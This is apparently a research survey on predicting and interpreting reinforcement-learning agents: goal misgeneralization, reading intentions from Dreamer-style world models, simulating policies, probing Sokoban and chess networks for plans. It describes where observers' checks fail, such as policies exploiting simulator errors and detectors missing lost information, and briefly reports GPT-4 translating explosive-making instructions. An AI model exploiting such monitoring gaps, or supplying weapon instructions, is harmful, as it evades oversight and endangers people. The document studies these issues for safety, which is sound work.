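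How much variety an agent needs in training depends partly on the training objective. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1 of every 1,000 training levels, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it there. This agent still gets 99.9% of the possible reward on average, so training that only approximately maximizes the average may never correct it. But its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, is as large as possible on the levels where it misses the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes expected reward, but not when it minimizes the worst expected regret. In grid-world tests, regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training on random levels, though they did not always find the regret-minimizing policy.

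### Does the reward predictor show the aim?

The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues had no world model, but a Dreamer agent could be trained on the same levels. On every training level, the agent touches the coin when it reaches the end. Even a world model that predicted these levels perfectly would not show whether the actor goes for the coin or for the end, because the decoded rollouts would look the same in both cases.

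An obvious reply is that the observer should look at the reward predictor. The designers gave the reward for the coin, the predictor learned that reward, and the actor trained on its predictions. In this case, however, the predictor learned from the same levels as the actor. It might have learned to respond to the coin, to the wall at the end, or to both, and any of these would give the right predictions in training. When the coin moves, the two networks may generalize differently:

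| | Actor goes to the coin | Actor runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects reward at the coin | Observer correctly infers that the agent is after the coin | Observer wrongly infers that the agent is after the coin |
| Predictor expects reward at the end | Observer wrongly infers that the agent is after the end | Observer correctly infers that the agent is after the end |

A Dreamer agent's actor and reward predictor receive the same latent state, so they may often make the same mistake. But training doesn't force them to agree on levels that neither was trained on.

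A planner can misgeneralize too, but its mistake is easier to find. If its reward predictor has learned to respond to the wall, the planner will head for the wall, and an observer can discover this in advance by testing the predictor on a level with the coin moved. Some planners generate a target before planning how to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a component that evaluates these targets can reject those that result from misgeneralization. A Dreamer-style actor has no such component because it never generates an explicit target.

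The reward is still useful evidence about an amortized policy, but how useful depends on whether training included situations in which the likely aims call for different actions. An observer could list the plausible aims (reaching the coin, reaching the wall, moving right) and check the training levels for cases that separate them. If the coin was in many places and the agent learned to collect it reliably, the explanation that it is after the coin is well supported. If the coin was always by the wall, the reward function can't show which aim the agent has, however well the reward predictor has learned that function.

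### Do habitual actions have intentions?

Someone who drives home from work every day may turn left at the same corner without thinking about it. We can ask whether this habitual turn is intentional, in the sense that the person turns left in order to get home. The same question applies to nearly everything an agent does when it acts from an amortized policy.

Philosophers can argue that an agent can act for a purpose without thinking of it at the time. For Elizabeth Anscombe, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason. The driver would correctly answer "to get home". A policy network usually can't answer such a question, but Ward and colleagues' definition supports a similar view because it concerns the choice of a whole policy instead of each action. A left turn can then have an intention behind it even if nobody deliberated about it, provided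 the agent chose the policy of turning left in order to get home.

In a Dreamer agent, though, the training procedure, not the actor, selected the policy. If the world model can reveal an intention, that intention seems to belong to the actor and its training procedure together.

On the negative view, an action is intentional only if a reason is at work when the agent acts. Donald Davidson argued that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. If the driver moves to a new house and one evening absent-mindedly takes the old turn, it would be odd to say that the driver intended to go to the old house. The habit explains the turn, and the purpose that produced the habit is gone. On this view, a frozen policy's actions have causes and a history, but no intentions behind them.

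The corridor with two exits shows where the two answers differ. Suppose engineers change both the environment and the world model so that the agent receives exit A's reward of 4 on the third step whichever way it goes, while exit B still adds its own reward of 2. Going left is still worth 3.24, but going right is now worth 3.24 + 1.62 = 4.86.

| Agent | Direction after the change | Did it intend to get A's reward, by the behavioral test? |
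|---|---|---|
| Planner | Right | Yes |
| Trained policy, frozen | Left | No |
| Trained policy, after enough retraining | Right | Yes, if the agent includes its training procedure |

The two sides can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the intentions belong to the network that acts or to the larger system that would eventually change it. When a deployed agent's weights no longer change, only the network is present, so the second row matters most to a person dealing with it. If that person treated the network's original purpose as a current intention, they would wrongly expect it to stop going left once the reward was guaranteed.

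The behavioral test is less reliable for a policy that does respond, because fixing an outcome often changes the agent's input as well. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 would translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. It may instead have failed to recognize what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

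The CoinRun agents also show that an amortized policy can be much more flexible than the driver's left turn. They avoided enemies and obstacles in many arrangements and kept heading for the end of the level, which a fixed sequence of movements could not do. If an engineer had placed such an agent at the end of a level and it had stopped running, the behavioral test would have supported the claim that it intended to get there, even though the agent had no world model and its designers never rewarded it for reaching the end as such.

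## Can one predict the policy's behaviour by running it inside the world model?

An agent that acts from an amortized policy doesn't work out where its actions will lead, but anyone with a copy of its policy and world model can do so by starting the model in the agent's present state and letting the policy act in it. If the model is accurate, this predicts the next few actions very well, even for agents that never plan. But the model is often wrong in the cases an observer cares about most, such as when the policy has learned to exploit the model's mistakes or when the situation is rare in the training data.

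### Estimating the chance of an event

For a Dreamer agent, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the memory hₜ and the posterior distribution that the agent has just computed from its camera image, and sample zₜ.
2. Feed the agent's chosen action into the sequence model, and sample the next z from the prior.
3. Let the actor choose another action in the imagined state, and continue for L steps.
4. Decode the states into pictures and check them for the outcome of concern.
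5. Start again with new random samples.

Running the policy inside the world model produces the same kind of rollouts the actor trained on, except that these start from the agent's current state and a person inspects them.

Let g(s, a) be 1 if the outcome occurs when the agent takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the chance that it occurs within L steps as

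P(g(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to L | sₜ, aₜ)

If the outcome occurs in m of N rollouts, the estimate of this probability and its standard error are

p̂ = m / N

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / N)

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a delivery robot will drive over some flowers in the next 20 steps. If the robot does so in 24 of 200 rollouts, p̂ is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.023, and the 95% interval is about 7.5% to 16.5%. Halving the standard error would take 800 rollouts. If the robot had avoided the flowers in all 200, the chance could still be as high as about 1.5%, so ruling out a rare accident takes many rollouts.

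This error accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for mistakes in the world model. Suppose the model predicts that the robot's wheels grip wet grass as well as dry, but the real robot would slide into the flowers 30% of the time. A million rollouts would then give a precise but wrong estimate of 12%.

### Four agents in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues tested how well an observer can predict agents that choose actions in different ways. They trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban, with four boxes to push onto four targets, for 25 million steps each. They then trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast each agent's behavior over the next five steps. The predictor always received the current board and action. In one set of tests, it also received some of the computation behind the agent's choice:

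| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor also received |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches in a learned world model | The rollout its search visited most |
| Thinker | Has learned how to use a world model for planning | All its rollouts and a summary of its search tree |
| DRC | Runs a recurrent network several times per move, without a world model | The network's hidden states |
| IMPALA | Runs a network once, without a world model | The last convolutional layer |

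The predictor had two tasks. The first was to predict the agent's next five actions, which counted as correct only if all five were right. The second was to predict whether the agent would stand on a particular empty square, which the researchers had painted blue. The color did not affect the game or the reward.

Trained on 50,000 recorded transitions, the predictor got MuZero's next five actions right 40% of the time from the board and current action alone, and 87% of the time when it was also given MuZero's plan. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. Even a predictor that decoded MuZero's plan perfectly would not always be right, because MuZero searches again after every move and may depart from the plan.

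The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately with predicting actions and didn't help at all with the blue square. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents may not represent the square internally because it doesn't affect the reward. A policy network may therefore contain little information about things that matter to an observer but don't affect the reward. A world model can still represent them if its designers train it to predict the whole scene. The world models in this experiment had an extra loss for this purpose, so even MuZero's predicted states were readable boards.

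In another set of tests, Chung and colleagues trained world models alongside DRC and IMPALA, which didn't use the models to act. The researchers ran each agent in its model for five steps and gave the resulting rollout to the predictor. One rollout was enough because the policy and the model were both deterministic. The predictions were better than those made from MuZero's and Thinker's plans. IMPALA is the agent most like an amortized policy, so a policy can be highly predictable even if it has no plan to read.

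Chung and colleagues did not try to simulate planners, because each imagined step would need its own search and the model would have to be accurate ten steps ahead instead of five. The comparison therefore doesn't show that planners are harder to simulate.

They then made the world models worse in three ways. One model had a quarter as many channels in its recurrent layers. Another had to predict a noisy game in which 25% of the agent's actions did nothing. The third had to predict a game that displayed the character up to one step away from its true position. In the small model's predictions, a box went through a wall and the blue square vanished. The character gradually faded in the second model's predictions and disappeared altogether in the third's.

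Action predictions usually degraded more for the simulated agents than for the planners. A plan can show what an agent is about to do even if the details of the board are wrong, but a simulated policy has to react to those details, and a board with no character on it is unlike anything in its training. For the blue square, neither approach was consistently more robust. These comparisons used only one trained agent of each kind.

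Chung and colleagues did not test Dreamer. Their method feeds the agent predicted boards, but Dreamer's actor takes latent states as input. This might make Dreamer easier to simulate, since its world model already predicts latent states and its actor has trained extensively on them. However, Dreamer's actor learned in the same world model that would have to predict its behaviour, whereas the Sokoban agents learned in the real game and the models were used only to simulate them.

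### When the policy has learned from the model's mistakes

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found two tricks that worked in the model but don't work in the real game. It moved in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting, and if a fireball began to form anyway, it moved in a way that made the fireball vanish.

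The agent could find such tricks partly because its controller received the model's hidden state. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Dreamer's actor also receives its model's hidden state.

To make the model harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber raised its temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. They trained an agent at each setting and then tested it in the real game:

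| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Anyone who ran the second agent in its own model would have predicted that it would survive almost to the end. In the real game, it did slightly worse than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. At a randomness setting of 0.10, the agent didn't need a trick to survive in the model, because the monsters there never fired, whatever it did. More randomness made the agents better, but it didn't make the model's forecasts reliable. At 1.15, the setting that produced the best agent, the agent survived longer in the real game than the model predicted.

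Training can favour policies whose returns the world model overestimates, even if the model has no general bias. Suppose ten policies would each earn 5 in the real environment, and the model's estimate for each has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training keeps the policy with the highest estimate, which will be about 6.5. Rerunning this policy in the model gives about 6.5 again, because the error is in the model and not in the sampling. A second model with equally large but unrelated errors would give 5 on average.

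Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Towards Safe World Models*. The value of a simulated test of a policy depends on whether the model is independent enough of the policy, and a model and policy that learned from the same data can fail together.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme example. Its simulators of a four-legged robot learned from 10,000 recorded steps, none of which included a fall, and were accurate on held-out recordings. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulation. Given the true history up to just before a fall, the simulators predicted the fall at most 12% of the time.

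In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy learned a ten-player battle game in long matches imagined by a world model. It gradually stopped fighting and won fewer real games, but no measurement taken inside the model revealed this. The model was well calibrated on its training games, yet in the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as there were. The remedy was to keep retraining the model on the policy's newest real games. An observer could check for such errors by recording the model's forecasts for a deployed agent and comparing them with what the agent then does, since accuracy on other agents' games is little evidence of accuracy on this one's.

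A policy doesn't always exploit errors in its model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when its agent swung up a double pendulum. But that agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so it can correct its errors as it goes. Dreamer's actor also receives a new observation at every step, but a rollout that an observer runs inside the world model receives none.

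### Models that took no part in training the policy

Using a separate world model prevents this kind of exploitation. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, ran robot policies inside a video model that had learned to predict the effects of the robot's movements. The policies had learned from human demonstrations. More than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the policy showed that the video model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the simulated and real scores of eight robot policies had a correlation of 0.989.

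These figures are averages over many attempts. A model can rank policies correctly and still mispredict what one of them will do next, which is what an observer of a deployed robot needs to know.

Separate models can also underpredict failures if they were trained mostly on successes. When a robot missed its grip in *DreamTrue* (2026), the standard models often showed it completing the task anyway. Their predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, which additional training reduced to 7.1. *GroundedDream* (2026) likewise found that ordinary world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. An observer who uses such a model to look for accidents may therefore miss more of them with weaker policies, where they are most common.

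### What disappears from an imagined future

Decoded rollouts can look convincing. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained a DreamerV2 agent to collect food from two patches, each of which gives less the longer the agent stays. The patch darkens as the food runs out. They let the trained agent act in its world model for 50 steps, more than three times as long as its training rollouts, and decoded the result into images. The images showed the patch changing color and the surroundings laid out correctly. But Fonseca and colleagues present them only as examples and did not measure how often the agent went on to do what the rollout showed.

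A rollout can also look plausible after losing the one thing that matters. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied a driving agent with an RSSM, the same kind of world model as Dreamer's. They trained a small network, called a probe, to detect from the latent state whether there was an obstacle ahead. They then applied it to imagined states further and further into the future. Its accuracy is given here as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle above one without, so 0.5 is guessing:

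| State | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|
| After seeing the camera image | 0.85 |
| 1 imagined step later | 0.79 |
| 5 steps later | 0.77 |
| 15 steps later | 0.71 |

The agent could represent obstacles quite well when it saw them, but they partly faded from its predictions. Without extra information about the obstacles' positions, it avoided none of them. An observer watching decoded rollouts might also see the car continue along a clear road.

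The evidence comes from a single trained model. Kwon and colleagues also point out that the probe was trained on observed states, so it may have missed information that the imagined states still contained in another form. A constant mismatch between observed and imagined states wouldn't explain why accuracy kept falling with each step, although a growing one might.

A rollout starts from a sampled zₜ, so some information may be lost before it begins. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, looked for a task variable in DreamerV3's internal states and could read it reliably from the full posterior distribution over zₜ, but not from the memory hₜ or from a sampled zₜ, even with 1,024 samples.

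Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, offer an explanation for part of the problem. They trained Dreamer-type agents on four control tasks, let the actor run for 50 imagined steps, then carried out the same actions in the real simulator. When the model started from an unusual state, its rollouts tended to drift back toward states that were common in training. For example, it might show a robot that has just stumbled walking normally a moment later. Because a trained agent usually does well, the common states also had high reward, and the model consistently predicted more reward than the actions earned. When it received a new observation at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation, not a firm finding, because they identified it mainly from plots.

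The usual way to detect when a forecast has gone wrong is to train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much they disagree. In the experiments of Berger and colleagues, disagreement was high at first for unusual states, then fell to normal levels as the rollout drifted back to familiar ones, even though the errors in the predicted body positions were still growing. In the driving agent, disagreement was no better than guessing (0.52) at distinguishing scenes with obstacles from scenes without, because all the networks had lost information about the obstacle in the same way.

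Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They trained a model on 427 hours of video from 210 tasks and attribute its false predictions to situations that the data covered poorly. They developed three signals that predicted where the model would fail, and used them to decide what further data to collect. As few as 50 new recordings were enough to adapt the model to an unfamiliar environment. This is encouraging for a developer who can collect more data, but less useful to an observer who needs to forecast a rare and dangerous situation before it has occurred.

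### Asking "what if" inside the model

Besides letting the model run unaltered, the observer might want to know what the policy would do if, for example, a door were closed. One way to find out is to edit the latent state to represent a closed door, then start the rollout. This works only if the door stays closed during the rollout.

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections to a world model's internal state last. They used three world models, including DreamerV3, on three tasks. At one step of a rollout, they edited the state to correct the model's prediction, then let the model run unaided for eight more steps. Their best method copied in the state that the model would have computed from the real observation. With a transformer-based model of CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had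 fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in an unedited rollout.

This kind of edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, but in five of them the benefit shrank over time. It also requires a real observation to copy from, which an observer asking about a closed door may not have. Yao and colleagues tried ten methods that work out the edit without one. Most had small effects. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on new test cases than on the cases used to tune them, and 25 went from helping to doing harm.

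In DreamerV3, Yao and colleagues changed the prediction for z, the sampled part of the state. When they later restored z to its unedited value, most of the effect remained, but it disappeared when they restored the memory h. An edit to z that doesn't reach the memory will therefore soon disappear. They also trained an editing method on its effects over the next four steps instead of on the immediate result. This improved the predictions for steps 17 to 24 in six of nine cases, but made the immediate result worse in six of nine.

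All these tests used a fixed sequence of actions. If a policy chose the actions instead, a fading edit could cause further errors, because the policy would react to a door that was closed at one step and open at the next.

An observer can instead ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. Vakalis tested this by running the same actions in the real environment and in the model, from the same starting state. In Cheetah, a simulated running robot, she measured how changing the actions affected the robot's speed five steps later. Three copies of one model represented the current speed adequately, but their predictions of how the changed actions would affect speed were worse than predicting no change. The overall change in the model's features was close to the real one, but the part that represented speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the real effect. Someone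 who checked only whether the rollout looked broadly right would have missed this error.

A different model did better, but it underestimated the effects, predicting almost none. On a second task, one of three copies of the original model failed badly and the other two were partly right. Vakalis did not test Dreamer's rollouts in this way, so we do not know how well they predict the effects of changed actions.

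A model can predict rewards well and still make these errors. Vakalis compared five sizes of another model, TD-MPC2, and found that their errors in predicting rewards were all small and similar. The largest was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting how the robot's state would change, and it performed very poorly when it used those predictions to plan.

### Knowing what will happen and knowing why

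Suppose a perfect forecast shows the delivery robot crossing the garden, flattening the flowers and leaving the parcel at the door. An observer can then move the flowers or stop the robot, which is enough for many safety purposes. But the forecast doesn't show which of these outcomes the robot intends and which are side effects.

The observer can narrow the gap by changing the starting state to run Ward and colleagues' behavioral test inside the model. For example, the observer could put the parcel at the door from the beginning and see whether the robot still crosses the garden. Simulation makes it easy to try many such changes, including some that would be dangerous to set up with a real robot.

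The results are reliable only if the world model preserves the observer's change. If an observer moved the coin in CoinRun, a world model trained only on levels with the coin beside the wall might drop the coin after a few steps or return it to its usual place. The observer then couldn't tell whether a policy that ran to the wall was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. The observer should check in the decoded images that the coin is still where they put it. Editing the starting image and encoding it is probably also safer than editing the latent state directly, although the encoder can also misrepresent an unfamiliar image.

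The Google DeepMind team did this with its robot policies. It used an image editor to add new objects to photographs of real scenes, ran the policies in the world model from the edited images, and then rebuilt the scenes with real objects to check the predictions. For the team's best policy, the model correctly predicted that having to handle an unfamiliar object would cause more failures than a new background or a soft toy on the table. It also correctly predicted that the robot would touch a person's hand when told to grab a block quickly, and that it would close a laptop with scissors still lying on it.

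In one edited scene, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, and there was also a banana on the table. The policy had never seen the brush in training, and in the simulation it reached for the banana instead. The original scene, where the instruction was to put the banana in the bowl, could not have shown whether the policy was following the instruction or just going for a familiar object, because either would have led it to the banana.

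## Can plans be read from the policy network itself?

Running a policy inside a world model shows what an agent will probably do. An observer could look inside the policy network to find out why. An agent that acts without its world model may still plan ahead, because a network can compute some consequences of an action within its own layers. Researchers have found this kind of planning in networks that play Sokoban and chess, but apparently nobody has looked for it in a Dreamer agent's actor.

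### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute for a given input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from them, such as whether a door is open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives its form as

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the vector of activations in one layer, W and b are weights that the researcher fits to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. A probe this simple can't do much work of its own, so high accuracy suggests that the layer already represents the property in an accessible form.

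Detecting a property with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose one layer of a robot's policy contains two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are both 1 when a door is open and 0 when it is closed. The next layer computes the robot's preference for going through the door as 3h₁ + 0h₂. A probe on h₂ would detect open doors perfectly, but changing h₂ would never change what the robot does.

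Researchers therefore also intervene on activations and observe how the output changes. They can add a vector to the activations, set some of them to zero (ablation), or replace them with activations from a different input (activation patching). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how behavior changes. The paper found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the information matters to the task.

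Probes can do well on activations that don't affect a network's output and poorly on activations that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) recommends tuning probes that predict quantities by how well interventions along the probe's direction work, instead of by accuracy alone.

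### Routes in a Sokoban network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to a DRC agent, the recurrent Sokoban player that has no world model. Its network runs its three layers three times before each move. Chung and colleagues had earlier found that a DRC agent's hidden states helped somewhat in predicting its actions, but did not determine whether those states contained plans.

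Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They expected the network to store its plan square by square, so they trained probes to predict two things about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

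Each probe classifies a square as up, down, left, right or never. Each layer has 32 activations per square, so a probe needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself. Adding activations from neighboring squares barely helped, which shows that the network stores its predictions about a square at the matching position in its hidden state.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of the agent's later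 behavior became more accurate over those rounds, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

To test whether the routes affect behavior, they built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. The agent normally takes the short path. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short path, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long path.

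| Layer edited | Agent walks the long path | Same, with random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, the edits usually made the agent follow a different route for a whole episode. This is better evidence of why the agent moves as it does than a forecast, because it shows that the stored route helps cause the moves.

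The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found strong evidence that a similar network represents a plan and uses it, but very limited evidence that it searches among plans. It found no sign that the network stores several plans at once or has a mechanism to compare their values. An observer might therefore see which route the agent is following without finding any alternative the agent rejected.

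*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network builds its routes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store planned moves. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there. Small patterns of weights, called kernels, extend each route one square at a time, so a planned move to the right raises the value for the next square along. The kernels therefore have to encode where each move leads, which is part of a world model.

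Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along the route. This erases the route's last few steps and lets another route grow. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked this account by erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. They also used the account to help the agent solve a larger board. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they made the route-extending kernels 1.4 times stronger. They studied one network in detail and found similar structures in four others.

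### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network can keep working on a plan from one move to the next. Leela Chess Zero's policy network runs only once per position, and the version researchers have studied most learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier model. That version is therefore an amortized policy in the strict sense.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves inside the policy network of the chess engine Leela. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In each one, the player has a single winning move, the opponent replies, and the player has a known follow-up. The network represents each of the 64 squares separately, so the researchers could patch one square at a time, replacing its activations with those from a slightly altered board.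 They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the winning first move. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the follow-up would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They excluded the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons. Among the remaining squares, patching the most important one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%. The network's first move therefore depends heavily on information about a square that the player would reach only on the next turn.

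Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe trained on the network predicted the follow-up with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

These results show look-ahead along one line of play in puzzles chosen to require it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended them to the player's third and fourth moves, where the effects were weaker. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two lines that were roughly equally good. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network favor the first move of the other, which suggests that the network considers both lines.

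But the effects depended strongly on the type of position, and the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the player's. This is odd if the network is simulating a game, although the replies may often have been obvious. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### A plan that the network doesn't follow

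A plan may affect the network's output without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues looked for puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though an earlier layer favors the right move. To find them, they applied Leela's move-selecting output stage to each layer, as if the computation had stopped there. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles.

They then repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as usual. The follow-up square still had an outsized effect, and probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move was still ahead just before the last part of the final layer.

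Most of these winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quiet ones. The late layers increasingly favored safe play, so Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activations in a direction that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. The network then found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

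An observer who read the plan in these positions would have wrongly predicted a sacrifice. A plan found in a policy network is therefore good evidence of what the agent will do only if the observer also checks that later layers don't override it.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Probes require access to a network's activations. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that under certain conditions, an agent's choices alone are enough to recover a model of its environment.

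The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as input, and always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

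Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate. If P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
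|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. But in the last row, the possible error is twice the probability, so a capable agent may have very little information about rare events.

The recovery procedure works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a delivery robot's policy "thinks" it is to slide when it turns on wet grass, and the true probability is 0.3. The observer proceeds as follows:

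1. Give the robot a choice of two goals. It can flash a green light, then make ten turns on wet grass and slide at most r times. Or it can flash a red light, then make ten turns and slide more than r times.
2. Record which light it flashes first.
3. Repeat this for every r from 0 to 10, and note where the robot switches from red to green.

The probability of at most two slides is 0.38, and the probability of at most three is 0.65. An optimal robot therefore flashes red up to r = 2 and green from r = 3. An observer can infer from this switch that the probability of a slide is between about 0.26 and 0.35. More turns would narrow the range. A robot with a high failure rate might switch slightly too early or too late, because it can choose the less likely goal without exceeding that rate when the two goals are almost equally likely.

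In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered transition probabilities with low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

The guarantee does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. A second theorem shows that if the agent must achieve each goal immediately after its first action, its policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not the probability that it will.

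*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose randomly, provided their failure rate is below one half. Both extensions matter for Dreamer because its actor samples its actions and usually works from camera images.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumption of general competence is hard to satisfy. If an agent's policy is deterministic, depends only on the current state and goal, and is suboptimal, then no fixed bound below 1 on its failure rate holds at every goal depth. The paper therefore certifies one transition at a time. For certified transitions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Outside the certified transitions, any model that fits the agent's behavior must differ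 from the real environment. The certification algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, so an observer can use it to confirm that an agent knows something, but not to learn a fact the observer doesn't already know.

### Two world models in one agent

The theorem doesn't apply to a typical Dreamer actor, which learns from one reward and receives no goal. The policy that always walks left in the corridor, for example, reveals almost nothing about where its steps lead. Agents that can follow many different instructions come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. If such an agent also has a separate world model, its policy may contain a second, implicit one.

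Richens and colleagues point out that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The procedure normally recovers the true environment, as far as the agent's competence allows, rather than the agent's own model of it. But they show that if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model instead, even if it is wrong.

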